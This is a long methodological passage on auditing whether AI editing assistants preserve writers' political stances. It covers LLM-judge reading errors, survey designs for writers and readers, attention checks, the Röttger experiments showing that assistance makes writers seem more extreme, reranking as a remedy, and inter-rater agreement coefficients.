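No model exceeded 0.7 with the default prompts. Moderate stances were usually the hardest to preserve. GPT-5.4 almost always recovered the two strong stances but recovered "Agree" and "Disagree" only about 14% of the time.

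In seven of the nine models, the most common kind of drift was polarization, in which a moderate stance became a strong one. It made up about four-fifths of GPT-5.4's drift. In the other two, GPT-3.5-turbo and gemma-3n-E4B, flips were most common. Movement away from neutral was the other major pattern, while movement from strong to moderate or from either side to neutral was less common. Liu and colleagues noticed that flips often occurred on propositions with words such as "ban", and that models sometimes confused cautious support with opposition.

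Part of the polarization may come from the task. The prompts name the five stances but don't explain what separates "Agree" from "Agree strongly", and a short argument that gives only reasons for a policy could reasonably count as either. Counting the two levels on each side as one raises GPT-5.4's preservation rate from 0.593 to about 0.92 and GPT-4.1's from 0.686 to about 0.95. The newer models in this test usually kept the assigned side but often changed its strength.

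The researchers tried to improve GPT-4o-mini's results by giving examples, shuffling the answer options and asking the model to check its work, but these changed the overall rate by less than 0.02. They also asked it to choose a stance in words before giving a letter. The detailed results list a rate of 0.559 for this method, but the main text gives 0.589. Both are close to the default of 0.570.

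Reversing the order of the answer options also barely changed the overall rate, but GPT-4o-mini recovered the strongest answer on each side more often when it was listed first. It recovered "Agree strongly" 93% of the time when that option came first and 83% when it came last. For "Disagree strongly", the rates were 91% and 78%. The order of the options could therefore distort a comparison between supporters and opponents.

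Reflection helped GPT-5.4 a little. Telling it to compare its argument or chosen label with the stance and correct any mismatch raised its rate of recovering the stance from 0.593 to 0.613. Asking it to do this as an impartial reviewer raised the rate to 0.637, and adding medium reasoning effort raised it to 0.775. But the added reasoning effort also lowered the rate for neutral stances from 0.721 to 0.607. When only the side counted, the rate was about 0.91, slightly below the default, so the overall improvement came from matching the strength of the stance more often.

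### Separating writing errors from reading errors

A failure in this test could mean that the model wrote the wrong argument or that it misread a good one. To find out which, Liu and colleagues asked nine people to label 100 arguments GPT-5.4 wrote about the proposition "The use of AI should be abandoned", 20 for each assigned stance. The annotators worked without AI and didn't know which stance the model had been assigned for each one.

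The researchers used the most common human label for each argument as the reference. They counted a writing error if this label differed from the assigned stance and a reading error if it differed from GPT-5.4's most common label over nine readings, and an argument could have both.

| Assigned stance (20 arguments each) | Writing errors | Reading errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 0 | 0 |
| Agree | 20 | 19 |
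| Neutral | 5 | 13 |
| Disagree | 0 | 20 |
| Disagree strongly | 1 | 1 |

In the writing errors for "Agree", GPT-5.4 argued the opposite stance. It was supposed to argue that people should abandon AI, but one argument began, "AI should not be abandoned, but its use should be approached carefully." For "Disagree", the writing was fine, but GPT-5.4 read all 20 arguments as "Disagree strongly". There were 26 writing errors and 53 reading errors in total, so reading was the larger problem on this proposition.

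Individual annotators matched the most common human label 74.3% of the time, compared with 47.2% for GPT-5.4's individual readings. The comparison favors the annotators because their own labels helped determine the reference. With nine annotators and five options, the most common label always has at least two votes, so the annotators' average agreement could never fall below 22%. A fairer test would compare each annotator with the other eight.

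The correction matters most for close votes, because removing one person from the majority in a 5–4 split leaves a tie. If all the disagreement came from 5–4 splits and the researchers broke ties at random, the annotators' figure would fall by about 16 points, to 58%. The drop would be smaller if some votes were more lopsided. The human advantage therefore probably remains, but its size is uncertain.

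The annotators also read all 100 arguments, so they could learn what a relatively strong one looked like. GPT-5.4 read each argument in a separate request and had nothing to compare it with. This may partly explain why it tended to choose "Disagree strongly". Adding examples of each level of intensity to the prompt would test that explanation.

The 100 arguments are also weaker evidence than 100 independent ones would be, because they all came from one model and one proposition, and those with the same assigned stance were often similar. GPT-5.4 may have been repeating one mistake when it reversed "Agree" 20 times out of 20. Across all 112 propositions, it reversed "Agree" only 7.6% of the time by default, so this proposition is unusual. Its tendency to return "Disagree strongly" for "Disagree" was much more general, at 86% across all propositions. Without human labels for the other propositions,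 though, researchers can't tell how much of that tendency came from how the model read the arguments.

The study is therefore good evidence that both kinds of error occur, but not of how common each is on other topics. Nine annotators are enough to identify an obvious reversal but too few to settle where most readers would draw the line between "Disagree" and "Disagree strongly".

A judge that reads moderate opinions as strong can bias an audit of edits in either direction. If it labels both versions, it may miss an edit that makes a moderate opinion strong, because it labels both as strong. If people label the originals and the judge labels only the edits, a faithful edit may appear to polarize the text. Researchers should have people and the judge label the same sample of originals and edits, without telling them which is which. If people label an original and its edit differently, that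 is evidence of drift, but if people and the judge label the same version differently, that is evidence of a reading error.

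## Asking writers and readers

Researchers checking an LLM judge against people have to decide whom to ask. Only the writer knows the intended stance, but finding out what the edited text conveys to an audience requires readers who haven't seen the draft. Writers and readers can give different answers without either being wrong, so an audit needs separate questions for each group.

### What to ask the writer

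Writers need to state their position before they see any AI text, because that text can change their views. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people who received suggestions from a model that favored social media were about twice as likely as a control group to argue that social media is good. A model that criticized social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. An assistant that edits a finished draft probably influences the writer less.

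For a text about the minimum wage, the procedure could run as follows:

1. The writer rates their agreement that the minimum wage should rise, and names any reservation that readers must not miss.
2. The writer drafts the text, and the assistant edits it.
3. The writer reads the edit alone and rates the position it expresses on the same scale.
4. The writer compares the draft with the edit, says how well the edit expresses their position, and marks any words that misstate it.
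5. The writer says whether they would use the edit.
6. The writer rates their own agreement again.

Researchers can compare the rating from the third step with the first. A writer who starts at 70 and rates the edit at 90 has reported that it takes a stronger stance than their own, even if they like the result. The last rating shows whether the writer's own view has changed, but it can't replace the first because the edit may have caused the change.

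Some of the edits should be controls, such as human copyedits and deliberately altered texts. Anyone shown an altered text needs a debriefing. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) secretly changed people's answers to political questions and found that false beliefs about their earlier answers could cause lasting changes in their attitudes. The same could happen to writers who accept a reversed text as their own.

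### What to ask readers

Each reader sees only one version of a text, chosen at random, and doesn't know whether an assistant edited it. Telling readers that AI was involved would add a second influence on their ratings. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate experiment with 261 people on that influence.

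These questions would suit the minimum-wage example. The agreement scale has the same anchors as the one Röttger and colleagues gave their writers.

| Who answers, and when | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Writer, before drafting | How much do you agree that the minimum wage should rise? | 0 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), with 50 for "ambivalent" |
| Writer, reading the edit alone | Going only by this text, how much does its writer agree that the minimum wage should rise? | The same scale, or "takes no position" |
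| Writer, comparing both versions | How well does the edited text express your position? | 0 (not at all) to 100 (exactly) |
| Writer, after those ratings | Would you publish this text under your name? | Yes; only with changes; no |
| Reader, first | Does the writer say where they stand on raising the minimum wage, even if they are undecided? | Yes; no; can't tell |
| Reader, if yes | How much do you think the writer agrees that the minimum wage should rise? | The same 0–100 scale |
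| Reader, next | How sure are you of that answer? | 0 (guessing) to 100 (certain) |
| Reader, after all the texts | How much do you agree that the minimum wage should rise? | The same 0–100 scale |

The first reader question separates "undecided" from "no evident position" because both would otherwise score near 50. The last question lets researchers check whether supporters and opponents of the policy read the same text differently. It comes at the end so that readers don't have their own opinion in mind while judging someone else's.

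A continuous scale can register a move from 70 to 78, which a five-label scale would usually miss, but a single reader's rating isn't precise enough to establish such a shift. Suppose ratings of the same text have a standard deviation of 20 points, and ten readers rate each version. The measured shift for that text has a 95% margin of error of about ±18 points. Averaging over 400 texts reduces the margin from reader noise to about one point. Ten readers per version are enough to measure the average shift an assistant causes, but too few to tell whether it moved a particular post by 10 points.

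Readers learn the task from practice items. These should cover a topic outside the study, such as whether schools should require uniforms, and each should come with an explanation of the answer.

| Practice text | Expected answer | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| "Sadly, bullying over clothes has left us no choice but to make uniforms compulsory." | Above 50 | An unhappy tone can accompany support |
| "Uniforms save money but stifle children, and I can't make up my mind." | Near 50 | Being undecided is a position |
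| "The school board will vote on uniforms on Tuesday." | No position | A text can discuss a topic without taking a side |
| "Some parents call compulsory uniforms old-fashioned. They're wrong." | Above 50 | A view the writer quotes may not be the writer's own |

Readers can't learn from any of these items whether a text deserves 70 or 90. More detailed instructions would probably make readers more consistent. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) gave professional translators a tutorial and a description of each score range for grading translations. The average gap between two translators' scores for the same text fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points out of 100. But translators apply a professional standard that a tutorial can teach. If researchers tell readers how strong "we must" is, the ratings partly reflect the researchers' perceptions instead of the readers'.

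### Showing one version or both

A reader who sees only edit (b), "Raising the minimum wage will cost jobs, but I still think we should do it", has no reason to suspect that the writer originally said "probably". A reader who sees both versions can spot the difference. In a review of research on such differences, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues explain that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, notes that people may ignore such an attribute when they see one option alone but base their choice on it when they see two. He adds that the experiments don't establish whether either way of judging is reliable.

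Separate ratings of the draft and the edited version are the right measure of perceived stance, because people scrolling through a social network see only the published post. Side-by-side comparison is better for listing the assistant's changes, including those that matter to the writer but that few readers would notice.

In studies of translation, showing evaluators several versions together has made their judgments more consistent and saved time. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, asked professional translators to mark errors in one translation at a time or in two side by side. They measured how consistently each translator marked errors that both translations shared. When translators saw both, consistency rose from 27% to 67% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German. Translators also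 agreed with one another more. In the main experiment by Zouhar and colleagues, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds.

Translators, though, look for errors in either setting, while ordinary readers of a post aren't looking for changes. Showing these readers two versions suggests that there is a difference to find, and they may give a trivial one too much weight. Researchers can measure this by including pairs that differ only in punctuation and counting how often readers report a change of stance. They should also vary which version appears on the left, and use different readers for the paired and single-text tasks, because someone who has compared drafts with edits will read the next single text with suspicion.

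### Attention checks and raters who use AI

Raters who click without reading add noise, while those who ask a chatbot for the answers replace human judgments with an LLM's, so the two problems need different safeguards.

*Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026) screened for inattention with three items in each batch of 30 posts that told raters which label to choose, and excluded raters who failed two of the three. A stance study can also use a text with an unmistakable position as a check. Researchers shouldn't exclude people for giving unusual answers to ambiguous texts, because those answers are part of what the study measures.

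Such checks do little against AI. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of standard quality checks, including logic puzzles. Newer checks work better. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a comparison in which 98% of respondents on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants, passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents passed. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Prolific's own detection tool correctly classified 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. The lead researcher works for Prolific. With 124 human surveys, the tool's true rate of wrongly flagging people as AI could still be as high as about 2%.

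People who consult a chatbot partway through a task are a more likely problem than fully automated respondents. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) estimates that fully automated respondents make up no more than 1% on most platforms. To measure chatbot use during tasks, the study linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users to 712,930 Prolific submissions. AI-assisted submissions were rare and came mostly from a few people, but the researchers who ran the tasks routinely approved them. The true rate may be higher because ChatGPT histories don't show the use of other assistants. Because the problem is concentrated, a cap on how many texts each person can rate limits the damage any one of them can do.

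The risk that participants will use AI for the task is greater for writers than for readers, who mostly move sliders. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that survey participants most often said they used AI because they needed help expressing their thoughts, which is what a writing study asks them to do. If AI wrote the supposedly original draft, the assistant may change it very little, and will then seem to preserve writers' stances better than it does.

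When *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested blocking copy and paste with 51 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, some answers still showed signs of AI. The researchers warn that people who can't paste may write worse answers. A more balanced approach is to tell participants plainly not to use AI and why, block known AI browsers, and record when writers paste text in or readers copy it out. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends relying on several indicators together, since any single one can be wrong. Analyzing the results with and without suspicious participants then shows whether including them changes the findings.

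### The experiments by Röttger and colleagues

Röttger and colleagues ran the largest study comparing the stance readers perceive in people's own writing and in AI-assisted versions of it. The study first appeared in April 2026 and now includes five experiments.

In the main study, 1,501 British adults, whose mix of age, gender and race matched the census, each responded to three of the 100 balanced propositions. They gave a rating, reasons and a paragraph for each. One of three models (Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or the GPT-4o version in ChatGPT) then wrote a new paragraph from only one of these inputs. Each writer worked with all three models and all three kinds of input. The writers edited the AI paragraph until they felt it reflected their opinion, then chose which version they would use to explain that opinion to someone.

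Another 10,017 people each rated ten paragraphs on 29 questions about the writer's opinion, personality, emotions and background, and about the quality of the writing. The instructions didn't mention AI. This produced about 2.9 million ratings of 10,008 paragraphs, which had around ten readers each.

Readers perceived writers as more extreme and more confident when the writers had AI assistance. The increases were 4.5 and 7.8 points on 100-point scales in the expanded version of the paper, compared with 4.3 and 7.4 in an earlier version. The three models shifted perceptions in the same direction on nearly every question. The direction was also the same when the researchers used only the first paragraph each reader saw, so fatigue and comparisons with earlier paragraphs can't explain it.

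The researchers' statistical model allowed for differences between readers but not between writers or propositions, because the fuller versions didn't run reliably. Treating ten ratings of one paragraph as independent evidence makes the results look more precise than they are. This is unlikely to matter for the average shift, because the main analysis covers 3,795 pairs of paragraphs. Even if the shift varied from pair to pair with a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error would be about a third of a point, or somewhat more after allowing for writers who contributed several pairs.

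The effect on extremity is an average over three tasks, and only one of them is editing, where the model receives a full paragraph. In the other two, it receives just a number or a list of reasons and has to invent most of the paragraph, so the full-paragraph results are the relevant ones for an audit of editing assistants. Across the 20 numerical questions, the average change was roughly half as large with the full paragraph as with a list of reasons. The effect on extremity was also strongest with lists of reasons, so the effect of editing alone is probably smaller than the average.

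The participants and setting also limit the findings. All the participants were British and came from Prolific. The writers had no reputation to protect, so they may have checked edits less carefully than people posting under their own names would. Readers knew nothing else about the writers, whereas friends or followers can draw on what a person has said before. The researchers collected the main data in June and July 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

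### Why acceptance does not show that the stance survived

Writers preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63.0% of cases, and in just over half of those cases they said it reflected their opinion better. They could edit the AI paragraphs but changed only 23% of them. This approval does not by itself show that the AI preserved the writers' stance.

But the same writers disliked AI making their political stances seem more extreme, which was one of the changes they were approving. When asked whether they were okay with it, they gave an average answer of 35.0, where 50 is ambivalent. About 69% objected to seeming more extreme, compared with 45% who objected to seeming more moderate. They were happy for AI to make their writing clearer, with an average answer of 80.8. A writer can choose a paragraph for its clarity and either accept the stronger opinion or not notice it.

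Interviews suggest how writers come to accept opinions they hadn't planned to express. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an assistant that inserted opinionated suggestions, then replayed each session and asked about their decisions. Many accepted sentences that they merely didn't disagree with. One said the suggestions "just kind of didn't contradict what I was going to say." Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they weren't wrong. Participants also admired the assistant's prose and felt in control because they could always change it.

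That study used deliberately biased suggestions instead of edits, and some participants did protect their opinions. One deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they weren't sure the benefits outweighed the harms. Writers can catch a one-word change in stance, but neither their approval nor a low editing rate shows that they looked for one. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that researchers made fewer changes to AI-written abstracts than to human ones, mainly because of qualities of the text such as readability.

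People can endorse a position opposite to the one they have just stated. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) asked people during Sweden's 2010 election campaign to rate 12 policy statements, then secretly replaced some of their answers and asked them to explain the altered ones. Participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed. Those who described themselves as politically engaged or certain of their views missed as many alterations as anyone else, so recruiting committed writers may not solve the problem.

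The effect also occurs when people choose between texts. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to pick the better of two AI responses, then sometimes showed them the rejected one as if they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91% of the swaps. These participants had less reason to care than writers reading their own opinions. Both experiments also used deception, whereas someone who requests an edit expects changes. Still, the results are a good reason to ask writers what position a text expresses before asking whether they like it.

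In a second experiment, Röttger and colleagues tested whether a warning would make writers more careful. They showed some of the 669 writers a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The notice had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. The researchers concluded that ignorance of this tendency probably doesn't explain why writers prefer AI writing.

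The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because it tested only a general warning. Writers who see one don't learn whether their own paragraph is too strong, and they may assume that it's an exception. Each version of the notice also reached fewer than 200 writers, so the comparison could easily miss a change of five percentage points in the editing rate. A stronger test would show writers how readers had rated both of their paragraphs, then let them choose again.

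### Choosing the paragraph that readers would read correctly

The third experiment, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers, tested ways to stop the models from making opinions seem more extreme. The models always worked from lists of reasons, which had produced the largest effect, and each writer went through three conditions. With no intervention, AI assistance made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme. With a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, it made them seem 6.2 points more extreme, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

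The third condition, reranking, worked better. The researchers used the ratings from the main experiment to train two versions of GPT-4.1 as predictors. One estimated the stance readers would perceive in an AI paragraph, and the other used the writer's list of reasons to estimate the stance they would perceive in a paragraph by the writer. The assistant generated ten candidates, and for each one a program calculated

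δ = |predicted stance of the candidate − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own text − 50|

A positive δ means the candidate would seem more extreme than the writer's own text, and a negative δ means it would seem more moderate. The program weighted the size of each δ in proportion to the share of writers who objected to a shift in that direction, so extra extremity counted more heavily than extra moderation. It then chose the candidate with the smallest weighted value.

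Reranking reduced the polarizing effect by 54.6%, to 3.4 points. This is convincing because the results were judged by people rather than by the predictors that had chosen the paragraphs. However, 1,469 of the 2,543 readers had also rated paragraphs in the main experiment about five months earlier.

The formula compares only distances from 50, so it can miss a reversed stance. If the writer's own text would score 80, a candidate that scores 20 has a δ of zero and counts as a perfect match. A model that starts from the writer's reasons will seldom reverse their position, but editing assistants sometimes do, so this matters to anyone who reuses the formula to evaluate them. Comparing the two predicted stances directly would fix this.

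Writers preferred the AI version in 58.9% of cases without an intervention and in 48.8% with reranking, which produced more faithful paragraphs. Reranking also reduced some changes that writers liked, such as seeming clearer and more confident. A developer that selects models by how often users accept their edits could therefore end up with a less faithful assistant. The experiment doesn't show whether the same trade-off applies when an assistant edits a full draft.

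The two remaining experiments tested whether AI-assisted paragraphs made readers trust their writers more in a game with real money, and whether the paragraphs were more persuasive. Even a perfectly faithful edit could have these effects on readers.

### Can clearer prose make the same opinion look stronger?

Readers who can't tell what a muddled paragraph is arguing may answer near 50, the middle of the scale. If an edit makes the opinion easier to recognize, their ratings will move away from 50, and the writer will seem more extreme even though the opinion hasn't changed.

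The writer's own rating can help distinguish an edit that clarifies the writer's stance from one that exaggerates it. Suppose a writer places themselves at 75, and readers place the draft at 65 on average. If readers place the edit at 80, the perceived stance has shifted by 15 points, but the gap between readers and the writer has shrunk from 10 points to 5, so the edit helped readers understand the writer. If readers place the edit at 95, the gap has doubled to 20, so the edit misrepresented the writer. This comparison assumes that writers and readers use the scale in the same way, which researchers can check with the human copyedits.

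In the data from Röttger and colleagues, writers who seemed more extreme also tended to seem clearer, with a correlation of 0.52. Clarity may have made opinions look stronger, but people with strong opinions may also write more clearly. The researchers also made a more informative comparison, between readers' perceptions and writers' own answers, and found that AI assistance made the perceptions less accurate. This is hard to explain if the edits only made existing opinions easier to see. Although accuracy fell overall, clearer wording could still have helped readers understand the most confusing drafts.

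Reranking removed more than half of the added extremity but only about a quarter of the added clarity, which suggests that much of the exaggeration wasn't necessary for clear prose.

A direct test would have human editors make unclear drafts easier to follow, ask the writers to confirm that their positions hadn't changed, and have new readers rate both versions. If readers rated the edited version as more extreme, but only up to about the writers' own ratings, the rise would be an effect of clarity. The question about how sure readers feel would also help. If the average rises mainly because fewer readers are guessing, greater clarity is the more likely cause. If readers who felt sure about either version also rate the edit as more extreme, the wording itself has probably become stronger.

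## What to do when annotators disagree

Readers who pass every attention check can still disagree about whether an edit changed the writer's stance. Better procedures can remove some of this disagreement, but the rest reflects real differences in how people read the text. An auditor who averages the readers' judgments loses information about those differences.

### Finding the cause

Each common cause of disagreement has a test that can reveal it.

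| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless work | Give raters some texts twice, and mix in texts with obvious answers | A rater contradicts their own earlier labels or misses obvious answers | Retrain or exclude the rater |
| Unclear instructions | Give new raters either the old or the rewritten guidelines, at random | Agreement is higher with the rewritten guidelines | Label the texts again with the new guidelines |
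| Ambiguous text | Collect labels from a fresh group of raters | The new group splits in about the same proportions, whatever the raters' politics | Report the split |
| Different background knowledge | Give half the raters a short factual note | Raters who read the note agree more | Decide how much the real audience would know |
| Different politics | Recruit raters from each side | Supporters and opponents of the policy give different answers | Report each group separately |

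One text can have several of these problems. Edit (b) turned "will probably cost some jobs" into "will cost jobs". Two raters might disagree because the instructions don't say whether a stronger forecast counts as a change, which new guidelines would fix. They might also disagree because only one of them takes "some" to imply "not many". *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (2022) classes this kind of implied meaning as uncertainty in the sentence itself, separate from vague guidelines and annotators' behavior. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (Sirotkina, 2026), a study of political images, also separates disagreement that better design can reduce from disagreement tied to raters' identities, but treats the boundary as a continuum.

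Carelessness is a sensible first check, because careless answers can look like disagreement from any other cause. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions*, checked raters only on items where more than 95% of 50 earlier raters had agreed, so that nobody was penalized for an unusual reading of an ambiguous text. For the main entailment task, about 40% of workers failed a five-question entry test. The researchers then hid further checks among the real items and blocked anyone whose accuracy fell below 75% or who missed four in a row.

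### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

Two studies of entailment labels tested whether disagreement disappears when researchers collect many more answers. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) took 500 sentence pairs from five collections and showed each pair to 50 people, who used a slider to rate how likely the second sentence was if the first was true. After removing unreliable raters and unusable answers, they had 496 pairs with an average of 39 ratings each.

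If disagreement were only noise, the ratings for a pair would cluster around one value. The researchers set aside ten ratings per pair and tested whether one cluster or several better predicted them. Most pairs had one cluster, but about 20% had a substantial second one, and the extra clusters generally improved the predictions. In one example, raters disagreed about whether "swatting" something has to be forceful.

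Giving annotators more context did not reduce disagreement. In a separate experiment, the variance of the ratings was 0.34 when people compared single words, 0.41 with full sentences, and 0.56 with a paragraph of context. Longer texts are also more tiring to read, which could explain part of the increase. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions brief. Stricter guidelines might have produced more agreement, but they would also have made the task less like ordinary reading.

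Nie and colleagues collected 100 labels for each of 4,645 items, 3,113 of them from the entailment collections SNLI and MNLI. The extra labels corrected the majority label on one SNLI item and confirmed that another was ambiguous. In the first, three of the five original annotators had said that a woman wearing headphones on a bench must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new labels were "neutral". In the second, three of the original five had said that a person gliding with a huge parachute was "falling to safety", and the new raters split 50 to 50.

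The new majority differed from the old one for 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items. These rates are high because the researchers chose items on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. The changes they found affect 3.8% and 5.1% of the full test collections. When a separate group of 100 people labeled a sample of the items, their answers split in nearly the same proportions.

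Disagreement among annotators also affects automatic checks. The NLI models that Nie and colleagues tested matched the majority label about 90% of the time on the examples where annotators agreed most, but only about half the time where they agreed least. Those models are old, but an auditor should still expect automatic checks to do worst on the edits that divide readers. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) argues that researchers should also find out why readings differ, which a distribution of labels doesn't show.

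### Party names and raters' politics

Human coders, like LLMs, can respond to a party's name as well as to the text. In *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017) gave each of ten coders 200 statements on immigration from election manifestos, with randomly assigned party labels or none. Coders were more likely to call a statement pro-immigration when the label named the Greens. Labels for mainstream parties had no effect. It is unclear how the label for the populist radical right affected coders. According to the abstract, it made them less likely to choose "anti-immigration", but a later paper describes the study as finding the opposite. The results suggest that coders relied on party labels mainly when a statement was ambiguous.

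The later paper, *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025), reports larger experiments with 2,000 people each in the Netherlands and the United States. Participants saw either a clear statement, such as that immigration should be made more difficult, or a vague one, such as that many immigrants are crossing the border. The speaker was either a named party or "X".

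People nearly always identified clear positions correctly. The vague statements took no position by a strict definition, but people still inferred one from about 85% of them when they saw the party's name and from about 80% when they saw "X" instead. Vagueness lowered the share of correct answers by 45 percentage points with the party named and by 30 with it hidden. These comparisons of named and hidden parties were exploratory.

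An assistant that softens a policy demand could make a political party's clear statement vague. If the party's name stays visible, annotators may fill in the missing demand from memory and report no drift. Hiding the name in both versions tests the wording itself, while leaving it visible tests what the real audience would perceive.

The evidence that raters' own ideology matters is weaker than the abstract of *Whose truth is it anyway?* suggests. The distance between a participant's politics and the party's had almost no effect on whether the participant identified the stance correctly. It had small effects for vague statements, but the direction depended on the country and on what the researchers counted as correct.

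Other studies have found differences between groups of annotators, though some are very small. *Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) collected eight labels for each of 2,050 passages from news articles. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to say that a passage agreed that global warming is a serious concern. *When Conservatives See Red but Liberals Feel Blue* (2025) reports significant differences by gender and political identity in labels for American images and Dutch texts.

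Asking annotators how others would answer can reduce the gap between groups. In *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) asked 1,590 Democrats and Republicans whether statements counted as arguments, including one that a higher minimum wage would help people out of poverty. Participants also estimated how others would answer, and the two parties' estimates were closer together than their own judgments. The researchers had chosen statements that divided the parties in a pilot study, so the results don't show how common such gaps are. In an audit, it could be useful to add the question "How would most readers describe this writer's position?" It shouldn't replace the question about the reader's own impression, which measures perceived stance.

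### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but raters who guess will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>)

Here P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement, and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did.

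Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement as 1 − D<sub>o</sub>/D<sub>e</sub>, where D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the items. It works with any number of raters and with missing labels. Its ordinal version gives larger disagreements more weight, which suits a scale from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly". *Misleading through Inconsistency* (2025) uses the ordinal version for five ordered categories and the unweighted version for three unordered ones.

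Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. The estimate assumes that raters guess only on hard items, and that a very uneven mix of labels is a sign that few items are hard. With two labels, chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of items given one of the labels, averaged across raters.

Suppose two raters judge whether 100 edits kept the writer's stance:

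| | Rater B: kept | Rater B: changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: kept** | 90 | 4 |
| **Rater A: changed** | 4 | 2 |

They agree on 92 edits, and each marks 94 as "kept" and 6 as "changed". The coefficients are:

- **Kappa:** chance agreement is 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887, so κ = (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887) ≈ 0.29.
- **Alpha:** observed disagreement is 0.08 and expected disagreement is about 0.113, so alpha is also about 0.29.
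- **AC1:** chance agreement is 2 × 0.94 × 0.06 = 0.113, so AC1 = (0.92 − 0.113) / (1 − 0.113) ≈ 0.91.

Kappa and AC1 differ here because drift is rare. Two raters who mark nearly everything as "kept" would often agree even if they guessed, so the 90 shared "kept" labels count for little in kappa. They count almost fully in AC1, which is based on the assumption that uneven labels reflect easy items. If the raters had agreed on 46 "kept" and 46 "changed" edits and disagreed on the other 8, with each rater marking 4 of those as "kept", agreement would still be 92%, but kappa and AC1 would both be 0.84.

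Published stance data show the effect of a more even mix of labels. In *A Longitudinal, Multinational, and Multilingual Corpus of News Coverage* (2026), two people agreed on 86% of 150 items, less than in the example, but their kappa was 0.77. Those figures imply chance agreement of about 39%, compared with 89% in the example.

The low kappa is a useful warning in an audit for rare drift. When one rater marks an edit as changed, the other agrees only a third of the time (2 of 6). AC1 can be high despite this problem. If rater B stopped reading and marked everything as "kept", agreement would rise to 94% and AC1 to about 0.94, while kappa would fall to zero. Nearly all the ratings that Sourati and colleagues collected were at the top of the scale, so their AC1 of 0.947 doesn't show that the raters could recognize a changed text.

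But kappa is unstable when drift is rare. If the raters had agreed that two of the disputed edits were changed, one from each side of the split, kappa would have risen from 0.29 to 0.54. Kappa also depends on how common drift is, so it isn't a fair way to compare raters who worked on very different sets of edits.

An auditor should publish the whole two-by-two table, since readers can calculate any coefficient from it. The summary should give the percentage agreement, kappa or alpha with a confidence interval, AC1 if the auditor wants it, and the agreement on each label separately. It should also show how the disagreement affects the main result, because that effect matters more to someone choosing an assistant than any coefficient does. In the example, the drift rate is 2% if both raters must mark an edit as changed, 6% using either rater's marks alone, and 10% if one rater's mark is enough.

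A larger sample with more edits that changed the text's stance would give a better estimate of the raters' reliability. To find more of these edits, auditors can include ones that an automatic instrument has flagged, add deliberately altered texts, and then estimate the drift rate from a separate random sample. They should calculate agreement from the raters' first, independent labels, because discussing or relabeling disputed items makes agreement look higher.

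An agreement coefficient can also fail to reveal political differences between annotators. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), raters' party affiliation significantly affected how they classified the subject of comments about COVID-19 vaccines, but kappa between Democrats and Republicans was 0.509, the same as among all raters. This can happen when one group chooses a label more often, but members of each group disagree with each other about as much as they disagree with the other group. Detecting such a difference requires comparing how often each group uses each label.

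### Combining the labels

A majority vote is simple and limits the influence of one mistaken rater. The annotators of *TikStance* (2026), a collection of political conversations on TikTok, worked in groups of three. They labeled disputed items again, and if they still disagreed, the item received the label that at least two of them had chosen. This gives each text a single label, but a 2–1 vote and a unanimous one look the same in the final data.

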